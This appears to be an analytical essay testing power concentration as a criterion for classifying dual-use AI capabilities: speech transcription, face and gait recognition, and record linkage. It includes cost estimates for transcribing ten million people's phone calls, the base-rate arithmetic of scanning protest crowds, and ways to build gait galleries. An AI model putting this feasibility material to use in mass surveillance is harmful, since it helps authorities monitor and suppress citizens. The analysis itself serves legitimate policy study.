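# Do speech, video and record analysis concentrate power? A test of criteria for classifying AI capabilities

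## Why are speech, video and record analysis a hard case?

Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it, to change the order in which they arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, and people who worry about advanced AI have since tried to apply it to particular AI capabilities. Following it requires sorting technologies into the two groups. Three AI capabilities are unusually hard to sort: transcribing speech, recognising people by their face or walk, and record linkage, which means deciding which records in different files concern the same person. They serve deaf people, doctors and census offices, but they also make it cheap to watch a whole population.

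Writers who take the strategy seriously disagree about surveillance. In 2002, Bostrom listed it with intelligence augmentation and information technology as technologies with wide potential to reduce risk, and saw a strong prima facie case for pursuing all of them as vigorously as possible. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, discusses the same passage in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). He found it fascinating that surveillance was included, since so many people regard it as a tool of tyranny, and he expects it to increase risk by default.

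Bostrom thought that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, and that for something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. For example, vaccines and diagnostics could come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology could come before many independent powers have the means of attack. In his view, bans fail partly because there is too little surveillance. More of it would make "necessary regulation" easier to enforce, an argument Bostrom developed much further in later work.

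Bostrom and Nielsen disagree less than these positions suggest. In a footnote, Bostrom conceded that dictatorial regimes could use surveillance, remarked that hammers can crush skulls too, and asked for the "two-way transparency" that the writer David Brin advocates, in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them. Nielsen's commentary does not mention the footnote. Nielsen leaves room for "provably beneficial surveillance", but only as a speculative design. Both accept that surveillance can serve a tyrant and can imagine a form that would not. They differ in their forecasts of who will run the cameras and who will be able to check on the operators, and neither passage contains much evidence for its forecast.

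*Existential Risks* also covers the catastrophe of a stable, repressive world government that realises only a small part of the good the future could hold. Bostrom imagined a small group establishing such a government through control of the first superintelligence, and he did not connect surveillance to this outcome. But anyone who accepts both this passage and the paper's passage on surveillance has to believe that surveillance lowers total existential risk while quite possibly raising the risk of this one catastrophe.

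### Four categories, and why one tool can fall into two

Sorting technologies into "dangerous" and "beneficial" is crude, and *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) later refined it. The paper recommends delaying or halting risk-increasing technologies, which harm society insidiously or could cause a catastrophe, and advancing three other kinds. A safety technology modifies the risky technology to reduce its harm. A defensive technology reduces the risk without changing the risky technology. A substitute brings similar benefits with less risk.

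In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, a member of the team, classes carbon capture as a safety technology because it changes what a fossil-fuel power plant emits. He puts the locks that have guarded nuclear weapons against misuse since the 1960s in the same category. Seat belts and airbags are defensive technologies, and clean energy is a substitute for fossil fuel. The peer-reviewed version of the team's paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the categories but renames the strategy. The 2022 preprint describes the idea as only one lens for generating policy options, which then need wider scrutiny.

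The three helpful categories are relational. A technology is a safety technology only with respect to another technology whose risk it lowers. That works well for a seat belt, which has one job, but badly for monitoring, because Sandberg also counts tools for monitoring compliance as safety technologies. A system that reads documents and matches shipping records to catch a clandestine weapons programme would therefore qualify. Much the same software, used to monitor a country's residents, fits the phrase "insidious harm" rather well. The definitions allow both classifications and contain no rule for weighing one against the other.

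Nielsen complains that this ambiguity is common. He gives five more examples: the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, missile shields, brain-computer interfaces, vaccines and geoengineering. A missile shield seems defensive, but it also lets a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. He reports that people he talks to often deny that a given example is ambiguous, yet disagree about how to classify it. Some find brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive, and others find them obviously offensive.

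Opinions about which technologies reduce risk also change. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth speeding up included superintelligence, because he thought it would help with nanotechnology and other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people today would say work on superintelligence reduces risk, and he wonders how much such judgements depend on people's current worries. He is also concerned that funders, who now pay for work under this heading, could make matters worse by misjudging it.

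Sandberg still thinks people can often judge a technology in advance when its risk follows from a defining feature (a nuclear bomb releases vastly more energy than a chemical one), when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for others to watch. For instance, anyone can foresee from the falling price of DNA sequencing that keeping one's genome private will become nearly impossible. Judgement is much less reliable for general-purpose technologies and those with many indirect effects. He gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev's work in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Soviet military censors passed it as harmless, and American engineers then used it in building a stealth bomber.

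Speech, face and record analysis fit these conditions only partly. They have improved gradually, so the trend is easy to see. If transcription keeps getting cheaper, at some point an agency can afford to transcribe everything it records. But they are also among the most general-purpose kinds of software.

The AI version of the strategy has the same gap. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from the research group Forethought, proposes limiting capabilities that pose major risks, permitting those that are generally beneficial and encouraging those that help people handle other risks. Its examples are easy to classify. It would permit AI for cancer screening and encourage AI for forecasting, and it treats AI that can do AI research as the capability most in need of limits. A reader of the note asked where the bright line around that last capability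 would run, a fair question even though most people in the field regard it as a central case. Surveillance does not appear in the scheme. Timing still matters, because small changes in speed can reverse the order in which a risky capability and its remedy arrive, as Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* points out.

### Power concentration as a test

One candidate for the missing rule is power concentration, meaning a shift that leaves fewer people able to decide what happens to everyone, with weaker checks on them. Some writers set the bar much higher. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) borrows from the sociologist Max Weber and treats power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. It defines concentration as extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower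 a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. It names mass surveillance, the monitoring of a population without individual suspicion, as one way to disempower people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the feared end state as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future.

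The clearest attempt to use the idea for choosing technologies comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *d/acc* (2025) he asks people to favour technologies that help defenders and, among those, the ones that distribute power. He adds the second condition because comparing offence with defence misses the danger from central authorities. He argues that people who accept central control for safety forget that "the center is often itself the source of risk". As an extreme example, he describes a hypothetical world in which everyone wears a tag that uploads encrypted audio and video, and machines analyse the speech and video in real time for safety.

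Two further reasons favour the test. First, concentration of power can do harm even when no AI system malfunctions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could lead to catastrophe, includes cases where the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend, so research that makes AI more obedient would not help. Second, the concentration could be permanent. 80,000 Hours reasons that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did all the economic and military work, and that a government run by AI systems might preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

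There is a reasonable case that concentrating power would reduce some other risks. A single AI developer would have no rivals and so less pressure to skimp on safety. If one country dominated the world, there would be no war between great powers, and fewer people would have the means to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours presents these arguments but replies that there are other ways to manage those risks, and that the scramble for dominance could itself be dangerous. It is unsure whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts disaster from concentration still has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail.

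The bigger difficulty in classifying capabilities is finding where in the chain of events power becomes concentrated. Many authors connect surveillance with state power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes state concentration advancing through AI-powered surveillance and automated governance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which a panel of experts answered questions over several rounds, gives a more detailed example. The three largest AI companies gather a critical mass of data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance. Each step depends on a decision by some organisation. Without the sale, the government would have to find its data elsewhere, even though the companies' models would be just as capable.

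### Skill, system and use

People tend to use the word "capability" for skills, systems and uses alike. A skill is something a model can do, such as turning audio into text, regardless of who runs it or why. A system combines a skill with data, sensors, an operator and a purpose. For example, an intelligence agency that wants to find dissidents might combine transcription with storage and a tap on the telephone network. A use is what the operator does with the system on a particular occasion, such as searching last month's calls for the name of a banned newspaper.

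People who disagree about surveillance technology are often talking about different levels of it (skills, systems or uses). Research funding mostly speeds up skills, and harm comes through uses. Systems fall between the two. They cost money, need legal authority and leave records, and a court or parliament can sometimes inspect them. The legal article *Unacceptable-Risk Technologies* (2024) shows how easily the levels are confused. Its example of a technology with unacceptable risk is facial recognition, but the worry about basic freedoms concerns how people have used it in digital surveillance and policing. Buterin focuses on uses. He notes that the link between how developers build a model and how people eventually use it is often unclear, and that the user decides the use, so he thinks legal liability for users fits incentives best.

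Face recognition also splits into two tasks, verification and identification. Verification makes one comparison to check whether a person is who they claim to be. Identification searches a database of known people, called the gallery, to find out who someone is. Both tasks compare faces, and one could count them as one skill or two.

### What a criterion has to do

A criterion that could guide differential development has to let whoever applies it reach a verdict before the harm occurs, because the strategy depends on timing. Sandberg invokes the Collingridge dilemma, named after the writer David Collingridge, in which the people with a stake in a technology rarely know about it when they could influence it most. Waiting for proof that a government agency has abused mass transcription means waiting until the agency has bought the system and trained its staff.

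The verdict must also stay the same when only the description of a system changes. A company can present one model as an accessibility feature, a tool for call centres or bulk speech-to-text for security agencies. If the verdict depended on the wording, anyone who wanted approval would reword the description. Nielsen's arguments over what is "obviously" defensive are partly arguments over descriptions written by people with a stake in the answer. A real difference in data, operator or purpose may change the verdict, because the system is then a different one.

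Finally, the criterion must not be over-inclusive, condemning harmless capabilities, or under-inclusive, clearing harmful ones. A criterion can easily avoid one fault by committing the other. "Delay anything that could help a police state" would delay every surveillance tool, but also captions, medical imaging and most language skills. "Delay only what has no civilian purpose" would spare captions, but it would also clear nearly everything else. Speech, video and record analysis would all pass because they are dual use, meaning they serve accepted civilian purposes as well as harmful ones.

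The ten cases below are for testing criteria against these demands. Eight of them form four pairs, and the cases in each pair share a skill but differ in the system and the use. The last column gives a starting judgement for each case that most readers will probably share. These judgements can be wrong, but anyone whose criterion reverses one should explain why.

| Case | Skill | What happens | Starting judgement |
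|---|---|---|---|
| Live captions | Speech transcription | A deaf person reads a conversation on a screen as others speak | Harmless |
| Phone-call search | Speech transcription | A government transcribes a population's phone calls and searches the text | Harmful |
| Face unlock | Face recognition | A phone checks whether the face in front of it is its owner's | Harmless |
| Protest scan | Face recognition | Police scan a crowd for people on a list of protesters | Harmful |
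| Gait clinic | Gait analysis | A doctor analyses the walk of a patient with Parkinson's disease | Harmless |
| Masked marchers | Gait analysis | Police name masked marchers by their walk | Harmful |
| Cancer registry | Record linkage | Researchers link a cancer registry to death records | Harmless |
| Resident files | Record linkage | A government fuses bought location data with its own files on every resident | Harmful |
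| Suspect photo | Face recognition | Police search a gallery for the person in one suspect's photo | Mixed |
| Officer identification | Face recognition | Citizens identify police officers by face | Mixed |

Some pairs of uses share a skill more closely than others. Linking a cancer registry to death records and building a file on every resident both require deciding which entries belong to one person. The two uses of gait analysis have less in common. The doctor already knows who the patient is and wants to know how the patient's walk has changed, while the police want to tell one masked marcher from another. Whether these are one skill or two depends on how narrowly skills are defined, so the problem of description arises here too. A criterion achieves little if it separates the two uses only by giving the skill two names.

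The two mixed cases are included because people who agree on the other eight can disagree on them. The suspect photo search starts from individual suspicion, so it is not mass surveillance by the usual definition. But it depends on a gallery that may hold a great many people who are not suspected of anything. Officer identification uses the same skill as the protest scan, again on people who did not agree to it, but here citizens are watching an agency of the state, much as in Brin's two-way transparency. People who judge by power concentration will be inclined to allow it, but those who object to naming strangers from their faces will not, nor will many police officers with families.

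## How do machines transcribe speech and recognise faces and gaits?

Speech, face and gait recognition all begin with a neural network that turns a recording into lists of numbers. A speech system turns those numbers into words. A face or gait system compares them with numbers from earlier recordings of known people. The accuracy of all three depends heavily on the quality of the recording. People unlocking a phone with their face hold it at the right distance and look into the camera, which people under surveillance usually don't do.

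### From sound to searchable text

A digital microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. Speech software usually cuts these measurements into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and calculates how much energy each slice holds at each pitch. A neural network called the encoder converts the slices into a list of numbers for each moment of sound, adjusted for the sounds before and after it. A second component, the decoder, turns the lists into text.

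The choice of decoder trades speed against accuracy. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition systems on the same recordings, with figures up to March 2026. The most accurate systems write the transcript piece by piece, basing each piece on both the sound and the text so far. Faster systems label all the slices of audio at once and then merge repeated labels. One, from the chipmaker Nvidia, transcribes 6,400 hours of short English clips per hour of computing, but it makes about two thirds more errors than the most accurate system.

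The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "meet me at the north gate at nine" and the transcript reads "meet me at north gate at five", one of the eight spoken words is missing and another is wrong, so the error rate is 25%. The missing "the" doesn't change the meaning, but the wrong hour would mislead anyone trying to be there. A search for "north gate" would still find the call.

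Machines now transcribe clean speech with very few errors. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), on a speech model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the model's gains over its strongest competitor in both percentage points and per cent. Together these figures imply that the model gets about 1.2% of words wrong when people read English audiobooks aloud, and about 2.2% on a noisier audiobook set. Error rates are higher for ordinary speech. In the comparison by Srivastav and colleagues, the best system gets an average of 5.4% of words wrong across eight sets of short English clips, which include meetings, talks and companies' calls with investors. On longer recordings, the best commercial system gets 7.3% wrong and the best open one 9.7%.

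Telephone calls are even harder to transcribe. *Responsible ASR* (2026) tested open models on customer-service recordings with the narrow frequency range typical of phone lines, and found error rates above 28% in English and above 43% in Hindi. The paper attributes the errors mainly to training data, since the models had learned from people reading aloud in good recording conditions. The models also did worse on the customers than on the company's agents, who mostly sat in quiet offices, and a wiretap would mostly record people like the customers. The models behind the English and Hindi figures include OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, first released in 2023, so newer models probably do better, and a model trained on phone calls should do better still.

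Speech recognition has quickly expanded to more languages. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) covers more than 1,600 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system could transcribe. This breadth somewhat reduces its accuracy in English, where its error rate on short clips is 8.1%, compared with 5.4% for the best system. Speakers can add another language with a handful of recordings. The aim is for communities to add their own languages, but an interior ministry could add a minority's language in the same way.

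Of the 86 systems in the comparison, 74 are open, so a user can download them for free and run them on private machines. No supplier can then see what the user transcribes or close the account.

Once speech is text, ordinary search software can look for a name or an address. A language model can translate the text, summarise it, or pick out calls on a topic even when the speakers avoid the obvious words. Rare names are the weak point of such searches, and developers are working on them. The tests of Alibaba's model cover "hotword customization", in which the user tells the model in advance which unusual words to expect. These could be drug names for a hospital, or the names of dissidents for a security agency.

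### What would it cost to transcribe ten million people's calls?

Suppose ten million people each spend ten minutes a day on the phone, with two people on every call. That makes 50 million minutes of conversation, or about 833,000 hours. Listening to all of it would take about 104,000 people a day, each working an eight-hour shift without a break.

Srivastav and colleagues measured how many hours of audio each open model transcribes per hour of computing on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor from 2020. The models' speeds on long English recordings determine how many processors would be needed to keep up with the calls around the clock. The last column is based on an assumed rental price of two dollars per processor per hour.

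| Model | Word error rate, long recordings | Hours of audio per processor-hour | Processors needed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Parakeet CTC 0.6B | 13.7% | 4,383 | 8 | $400 |
| Nvidia Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 10.7% | 1,000 | 35 | $1,700 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 9.7% | 418 | 83 | $4,000 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 11.2% | 69 | 506 | $24,000 |

At an assumed $20 a day each, the listeners would cost about $2.1 million a day. Parakeet TDT would do the work for about a fifth of a cent per hour of audio, less than a thousandth of the listeners' wages. A transcription service would charge more to cover its staff and profit. At, say, 30 cents per hour of audio, it would cost $250,000 a day, about an eighth of the wages. These prices are rough guesses, but tripling any one of them or cutting it to a third would still leave the listeners the most expensive option.

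The estimate leaves out the tap on the telephone network and the cost of storing the audio. At 150 words a minute, a day's calls come to 7.5 billion words, or about 45 gigabytes of text, which fits on a memory stick. A language model that read all of it would process roughly ten billion tokens, or word fragments. At an assumed ten cents per million tokens, that would add $1,000 a day.

At the 28% error rate for customer-service calls, a search of the transcripts for a banned newspaper would miss more than a quarter of the mentions. If a caller named the paper three times and the errors were independent, the search would miss all three only about 2% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because errors cluster on bad lines and unfamiliar accents, and a newspaper's name is more likely to be mistranscribed than a common word. The search would also return 750 false hits a day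 if transcription errors produced the paper's name once in ten million words.

So a transcript is weak evidence of what any one person said. This matters more to a court than to an agency that only wants to know which recordings a person should listen to. Even the cheapest model in the table may be good enough for that.

Live captions and phone-call search both rely on transcribing speech, but their needs differ somewhat. A deaf person needs captions for one conversation at a time, within a second or two of the words being spoken. Transcribing a thousand hours of audio in an hour doesn't help them, but it is very useful to anyone with a large stock of recordings, such as a broadcaster, a call centre or an intelligence agency. Better accuracy on noisy phone lines would help both the deaf caller and the agency.

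### How does software match a face?

A face recognition system first uses a detector to locate each face in a picture. It then usually rotates and scales each face so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network turns the result into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photos of many people, adjusting it until photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones.

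The network learns to separate faces in general, so it also works on people who were not in the training data. The operator can add someone to a gallery by running one photo through the network and storing the embedding with a name, without retraining the network.

A common way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine distance:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 1 if they are unrelated. The software declares a match when the distance is at or below a threshold the operator sets. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) applies this rule to searches of a small gallery, where the software returns every photo within the threshold.

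Verification uses the rule once, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored embedding. A false match lets a stranger in, and a false non-match locks the owner out. A stricter threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. With good photos, current software can keep both errors rare. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested four commercial algorithms at false match rates between one in 1,000 and one in a million. At every setting, the algorithms missed at most 1% of the pairs that showed the same person.

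Identification repeats the comparison for every face in the gallery. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people match low-resolution faces, describes the two errors this can produce. A false positive identification picks out the wrong person, and a false negative identification fails to pick out someone who is in the gallery.

Searching a large gallery gives a false match many more chances to occur. If the false match rate for one comparison is *f* and the gallery holds *N* people, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is roughly

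1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. A threshold with a false match rate of one in a million is very safe for a phone. In a gallery of 12 million, it would return about 12 wrong people for every stranger searched. To keep false positives down to 0.3% of searches, the rate for a single comparison would have to be about one in four billion. (The formula treats comparisons as independent, which they are not, because relatives and lookalikes share features.)

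Some laws treat verification and identification very differently, as a later section explains, but the software for the two tasks is much more similar. Identification needs a gallery, a fast way to search it and a far stricter threshold, but it can use the same embeddings as verification. In July 2025 the American company Paravision entered algorithms from one generation of its software in the official US tests of both tasks, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

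### How accurate are searches of millions of faces?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the official tests of face recognition since 1999. Developers submit their software and NIST runs it on its own photos. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that NIST has tested more than 400 algorithms, with galleries of up to 12 million people.

Face recognition has improved quickly. NIST reported that searches failed to return a matching photo from the database 5% of the time in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. It credited the drop to convolutional neural networks, which suit images. In the newest round, in August 2026, the French company IDEMIA came first on the gallery of 12 million. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) also says that it cut its errors on border photos by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. Its announcement gives ranks but no error rates.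 Competitors are close behind, and Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reports that the gaps between vendors are narrowing.

*FRVT 1:N Identification*, a summary of NIST's March 2023 results by the vendor Neurotechnology, is a fuller source that gives error rates for both kinds of mistake and the gallery sizes. NIST runs each test in two ways. In the identification test, it sets a threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery return anyone. In the investigation test, it sets no threshold, and the software returns a fixed number of candidates for a human to check. The table gives the share of searches in which the best system on each test missed a person who was in the gallery.

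| Search photo and gallery | Gallery size | Missed, with false positives held at 0.3% | Right person not ranked first, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshot against mugshots | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Police mugshot against mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Border photo against visa photos | 1.6 million | 0.16% | 0.09% |
| Webcam photo against mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 0.54% |
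| Border photos at least ten years apart | 1.6 million | 1.23% | 0.45% |
| Immigration kiosk photo against visa photos | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 3.87% |
| Side view against mugshots | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 5.17% |

Trade press coverage from the same period supports the table's top row. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that IDEMIA's software found the right person for 99.88% of the faces in the 12-million mugshot category. The table's rates are more than three years old, and the best systems have presumably improved since.

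The gallery in the first row is more than seven times the size of the one in the second, yet the miss rate is only 0.12%, against 0.10%. A bad camera angle raises the miss rate far more. Travellers at an immigration kiosk look down at a touchscreen while a camera above it takes their picture, sometimes cutting off part of the face, and the best system misses almost 5% of them. Some vendors' algorithms do much worse, and Neurotechnology's own missed 24%.

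Speed no longer limits searches much either. ROC (2025), an American vendor, says its software searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds in NIST's test.

The table has no results for pole-mounted cameras filming moving crowds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports an error rate of about one in 1,000 in cooperative settings such as phone unlocking, and says that accuracy on surveillance images is much lower and harder to measure. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* describes the standard benchmarks for low-quality images as "far from being solved". Error rates also still differ between demographic groups, so the rate for some groups can be much higher than the average. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that these differences persisted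 in the verification results of September 2026.

### What happens when nobody in the gallery is the right person?

The investigation test resembles a police search to identify one suspect from a photo, which is one of the two mixed cases among the ten. With no threshold, the software returns its nearest candidates even if the suspect is not in the gallery, and a human examiner then has to reject them all.

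Argueta and Bowyer (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, studied what happens when police put the top candidate from a face recognition search in a photo lineup and show it to a witness. They drew the wrong "suspect" from galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images. When the gallery was larger, witnesses were more likely to pick the wrong person and were more confident in their choice. A likely reason is that a bigger gallery contains closer lookalikes. Argueta and Bowyer note that police use of this procedure has played a part in a number of wrongful arrests, and they question whether a lineup alone should be enough for an arrest.

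Better matching doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because the better the software is at finding similar faces, the more a wrong candidate will look like the suspect. Human review is therefore a less dependable safeguard than it sounds. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* showed people pairs of photos that an algorithm had wrongly matched. How often they noticed the mistake depended on the algorithm and how strict its matching threshold was.

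### Ten wanted people in a crowd of 50,000

Scanning a crowd is a different problem again, because almost everyone who walks past is not in the gallery. Suppose that 50,000 people attend a march, ten of them are on a watch list, and the system finds nine of those ten. If it also raises one false alert per 1,000 faces, it produces about 50 false alerts. Only 9 of the 59 alerts, or 15%, are then correct, although a seller could truthfully advertise that the system clears 99.9% of people who are not on the list.

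With one false alert per 100,000 faces, the expected number of false alerts falls to half of one, and about 95% of alerts are right. In general, if *p* is the share of the crowd on the list, *h* the share of those people the system finds, and *a* the false alert rate, the share of alerts that are right is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × a)

At the 0.3% that NIST uses for its identification test, the same march would produce about 150 false alerts and nine correct ones.

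The example holds the hit rate at 90% while the false alert rate changes by a factor of 100. That would be easy with mugshots, but on crowd video a threshold strict enough to cut false alerts that far could miss many of the ten people, and even 90% may be too optimistic. Operators also usually scan more than once. At half a false alert per march, a city that scanned a crowd of this size every day would still wrongly stop more than 180 people a year.

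Arithmetic of this kind is often cited as a reason to doubt face surveillance, and it is a good one when targets are rare. It is a much weaker reason in the protest scan from the ten cases, because there the police may have a long list. If 5,000 of the 50,000 marchers are on it, and the system raises one false alert per 1,000 faces, it raises 4,500 correct alerts and about 45 false ones, so 99% of alerts are right. A longer list gives each stranger more chances to match, so the police would need a stricter threshold to keep the rate at one per 1,000, which is feasible with good cameras. The same software can therefore be effective against a mass movement even if, with the same error rates, it is a poor tool for finding ten fugitives.

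If the aim is to frighten people away from marches, a system may still work even if it sometimes leads to the wrong person being detained.

### Recognising people by their walk

Gait recognition is meant to identify people whose faces the camera cannot see. The software usually begins by cutting the walker out of each video frame to leave a silhouette, or by estimating where the joints are. A network then turns the whole sequence into an embedding that captures body shape as well as movement. Matching then works as it does for faces.

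Gait researchers mostly report rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the right person is ranked first. The classic laboratory dataset, CASIA-B, contains 124 people filmed from 11 angles. *Watch Where You Move* (2025) lists one method's accuracy on it as 96.9% for normal walking, 93.5% when people carried a bag and 86.5% when they had changed their clothes.

*Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) describes two larger datasets from real places: Gait3D, recorded with 39 cameras in a supermarket, and GREW, which has 26,345 people from 882 cameras. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reached 76.7% on Gait3D and 81.0% on GREW. Clothing causes errors here too. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reported 64.8% on the clothing test of SUSTech1K, an outdoor dataset, and called that remarkable. Accuracy falls sharply when something hides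 part of the body. The method in *Mind the Gap* (2025), designed for this problem, got 26.2% in one such test, about a third of what the underlying model scored on people in full view.

These figures come from different methods on different datasets, so the fall from 97% to 26% is not a precise measure of how much street conditions reduce accuracy. But accuracy falls with each change that makes the test more like a real street, and a march combines several of these conditions, since marchers wear winter coats, carry banners and block the camera's view of each other.

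Rank-1 accuracy also overstates how well the technology would work in a city. Each test search is for someone whose walk is in the gallery, so there is always a correct match, whereas most passers-by in a city would not be on any list. The supermarket test set also holds only 1,000 people, far fewer than a city. As of November 2026 the field still relies on these measures. *DPAGait* (2026), one of the latest papers, evaluates its method on SUSTech1K, Gait3D, GREW and a clothing dataset of 200 people, using rank-1 accuracy and similar ranking scores.

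IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, runs a programme of harder tests called BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range). According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade's work, the programme aims to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through air turbulence, or from drones and watchtowers that look down at a steep angle. The survey calls identification from aerial footage very challenging, even for humans.

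*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes a BRIAR system that combines face, body shape and gait, and tests it on footage that includes faces and on footage where only the body is usable. The system's developers also submitted it to NIST's 2025 evaluation of faces in video for an independent check.

*Mind the Gap* tested its gait method on BRIAR footage and used a measure that does count false matches: the share of true pairs the software accepts when it wrongly accepts 1% of false pairs. That is a much laxer standard than in the face experiment above, where the settings ranged from one in 1,000 to one in a million. At a false alert rate of 1%, the march of 50,000 would produce 500 false alerts and nine correct ones, even if gait software found 90% of its targets.

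A government that wants to name masked marchers by their walk also needs a gallery of recorded walks linked to names. Passport offices hold a photo of nearly every adult who travels, but they do not routinely film how citizens walk. An agency could build a gallery by recording people's gait whenever a camera identifies them by face. Gait would then serve mainly to follow known people between cameras after they cover their faces. Error rates too high for picking a stranger out of a city might be tolerable for this smaller task.

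The doctor at the gait clinic looks for changes in a patient's walk, such as shorter steps or a slower pace. A recognition network learns to ignore such changes, because it has to match the same person in different shoes, with a bag, or on a bad day. Both uses can start from the same estimates of where the joints are, but progress on gait recognition benchmarks does little for the clinic, because the network is trained to ignore what the doctor needs to see. Of the four pairs among the ten cases, this is the one where a technical line between harmless and harmful uses looks most realistic, though better joint estimates would help both.

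### General models already do the speech part

An operator can run the phone-call search with a model that was not trained for surveillance and whose developer may never have considered wiretaps. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, a general model that also handles text and images, comes ninth in the comparison by Srivastav and colleagues, with an error rate of 6.0% on short English clips. Several of the systems above it attach a speech encoder to a language model that was already trained on large amounts of text and still works on its own. An operator can transcribe a call and then ask for a summary, a translation or a list of the people mentioned.

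This makes it hard to slow the harmful use by slowing the skill. To hold back phone-call search this way, someone would have to hold back general models that process sound and the 74 open systems that people can already download.

Face and gait recognition still come mostly from specialised software. The entrants in NIST's tests are dedicated algorithms, and a general model that can describe a photo still lacks a gallery of 12 million embeddings to search. But a general model that can write and run code could use a face recogniser as a tool, much as a police analyst does. The specialised software is not specific to surveillance. The network that checks a traveller against a passport can also produce the embeddings for a watch list, but the operator has to add the photos and names.

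## How do machines join scattered records into one file on a person?

Most of a state's information about its residents is in separate files that different offices set up for different purposes. Files that share an identity number for each person can be joined by a simple lookup. Many files share no such number, so linkage software has to rely on names, birth dates and addresses. People marry, move house and give false names, and clerks make typing errors, so one person's records can appear to belong to several people, or different people's records to one person.

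The justice system of England and Wales is a typical case. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* lists six databases, mostly from the courts, prisons and probation service, that together hold about 66 million records, including duplicates. The ministry joins them with Splink, a free program its staff wrote after finding that existing packages could not handle tens of millions of records.

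Splink uses a method that is more than fifty years old. Winkler, of the US Census Bureau, credits the basic idea to the geneticist Howard Newcombe, who published it around 1960. Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, published the mathematical theory in 1969 in *Theory for Record Linkage*.

### From raw files to linked records

Linkage starts with cleaning the records so that trivial differences don't count as disagreements. The ministry's software puts names in capitals, standardises punctuation, drops invalid postcodes and writes every birth date in the same format.

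The next step is blocking, which means comparing only plausible pairs. Two files of 100,000 records each make ten billion possible pairs, which Fellegi and Sunter thought too expensive to compare on the largest computers of their day. Two files of ten million make 100 trillion. A program might therefore compare only records that share a first name or a surname. Splink's *Choosing blocking rules to optimise runtime* warns that a rule that is too loose can make the job fail, and one that is too tight loses true links. The rule above would miss the link between a woman's records if she had taken her husband's surname and a clerk had misspelled her first name.

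The program then scores each remaining pair by how likely the two records are to describe one person. Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a clerk reviews the rest. They proved that, for whatever error rates the user accepts, their rule leaves as few pairs as possible for the clerk. This mattered because clerks were expensive, and Fellegi and Sunter doubted the usefulness of a process that left many pairs undecided. A user who can tolerate more errors can set the two thresholds equal and do without clerks.

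The Ministry of Justice's software usually links every pair of records that scores above a single threshold automatically, though in some applications a member of staff chooses from a list of candidates. People also label a sample of pairs by hand to check the software. The ministry does not treat these labels as the truth, because people cannot be sure which records match and different people label the same pairs differently.

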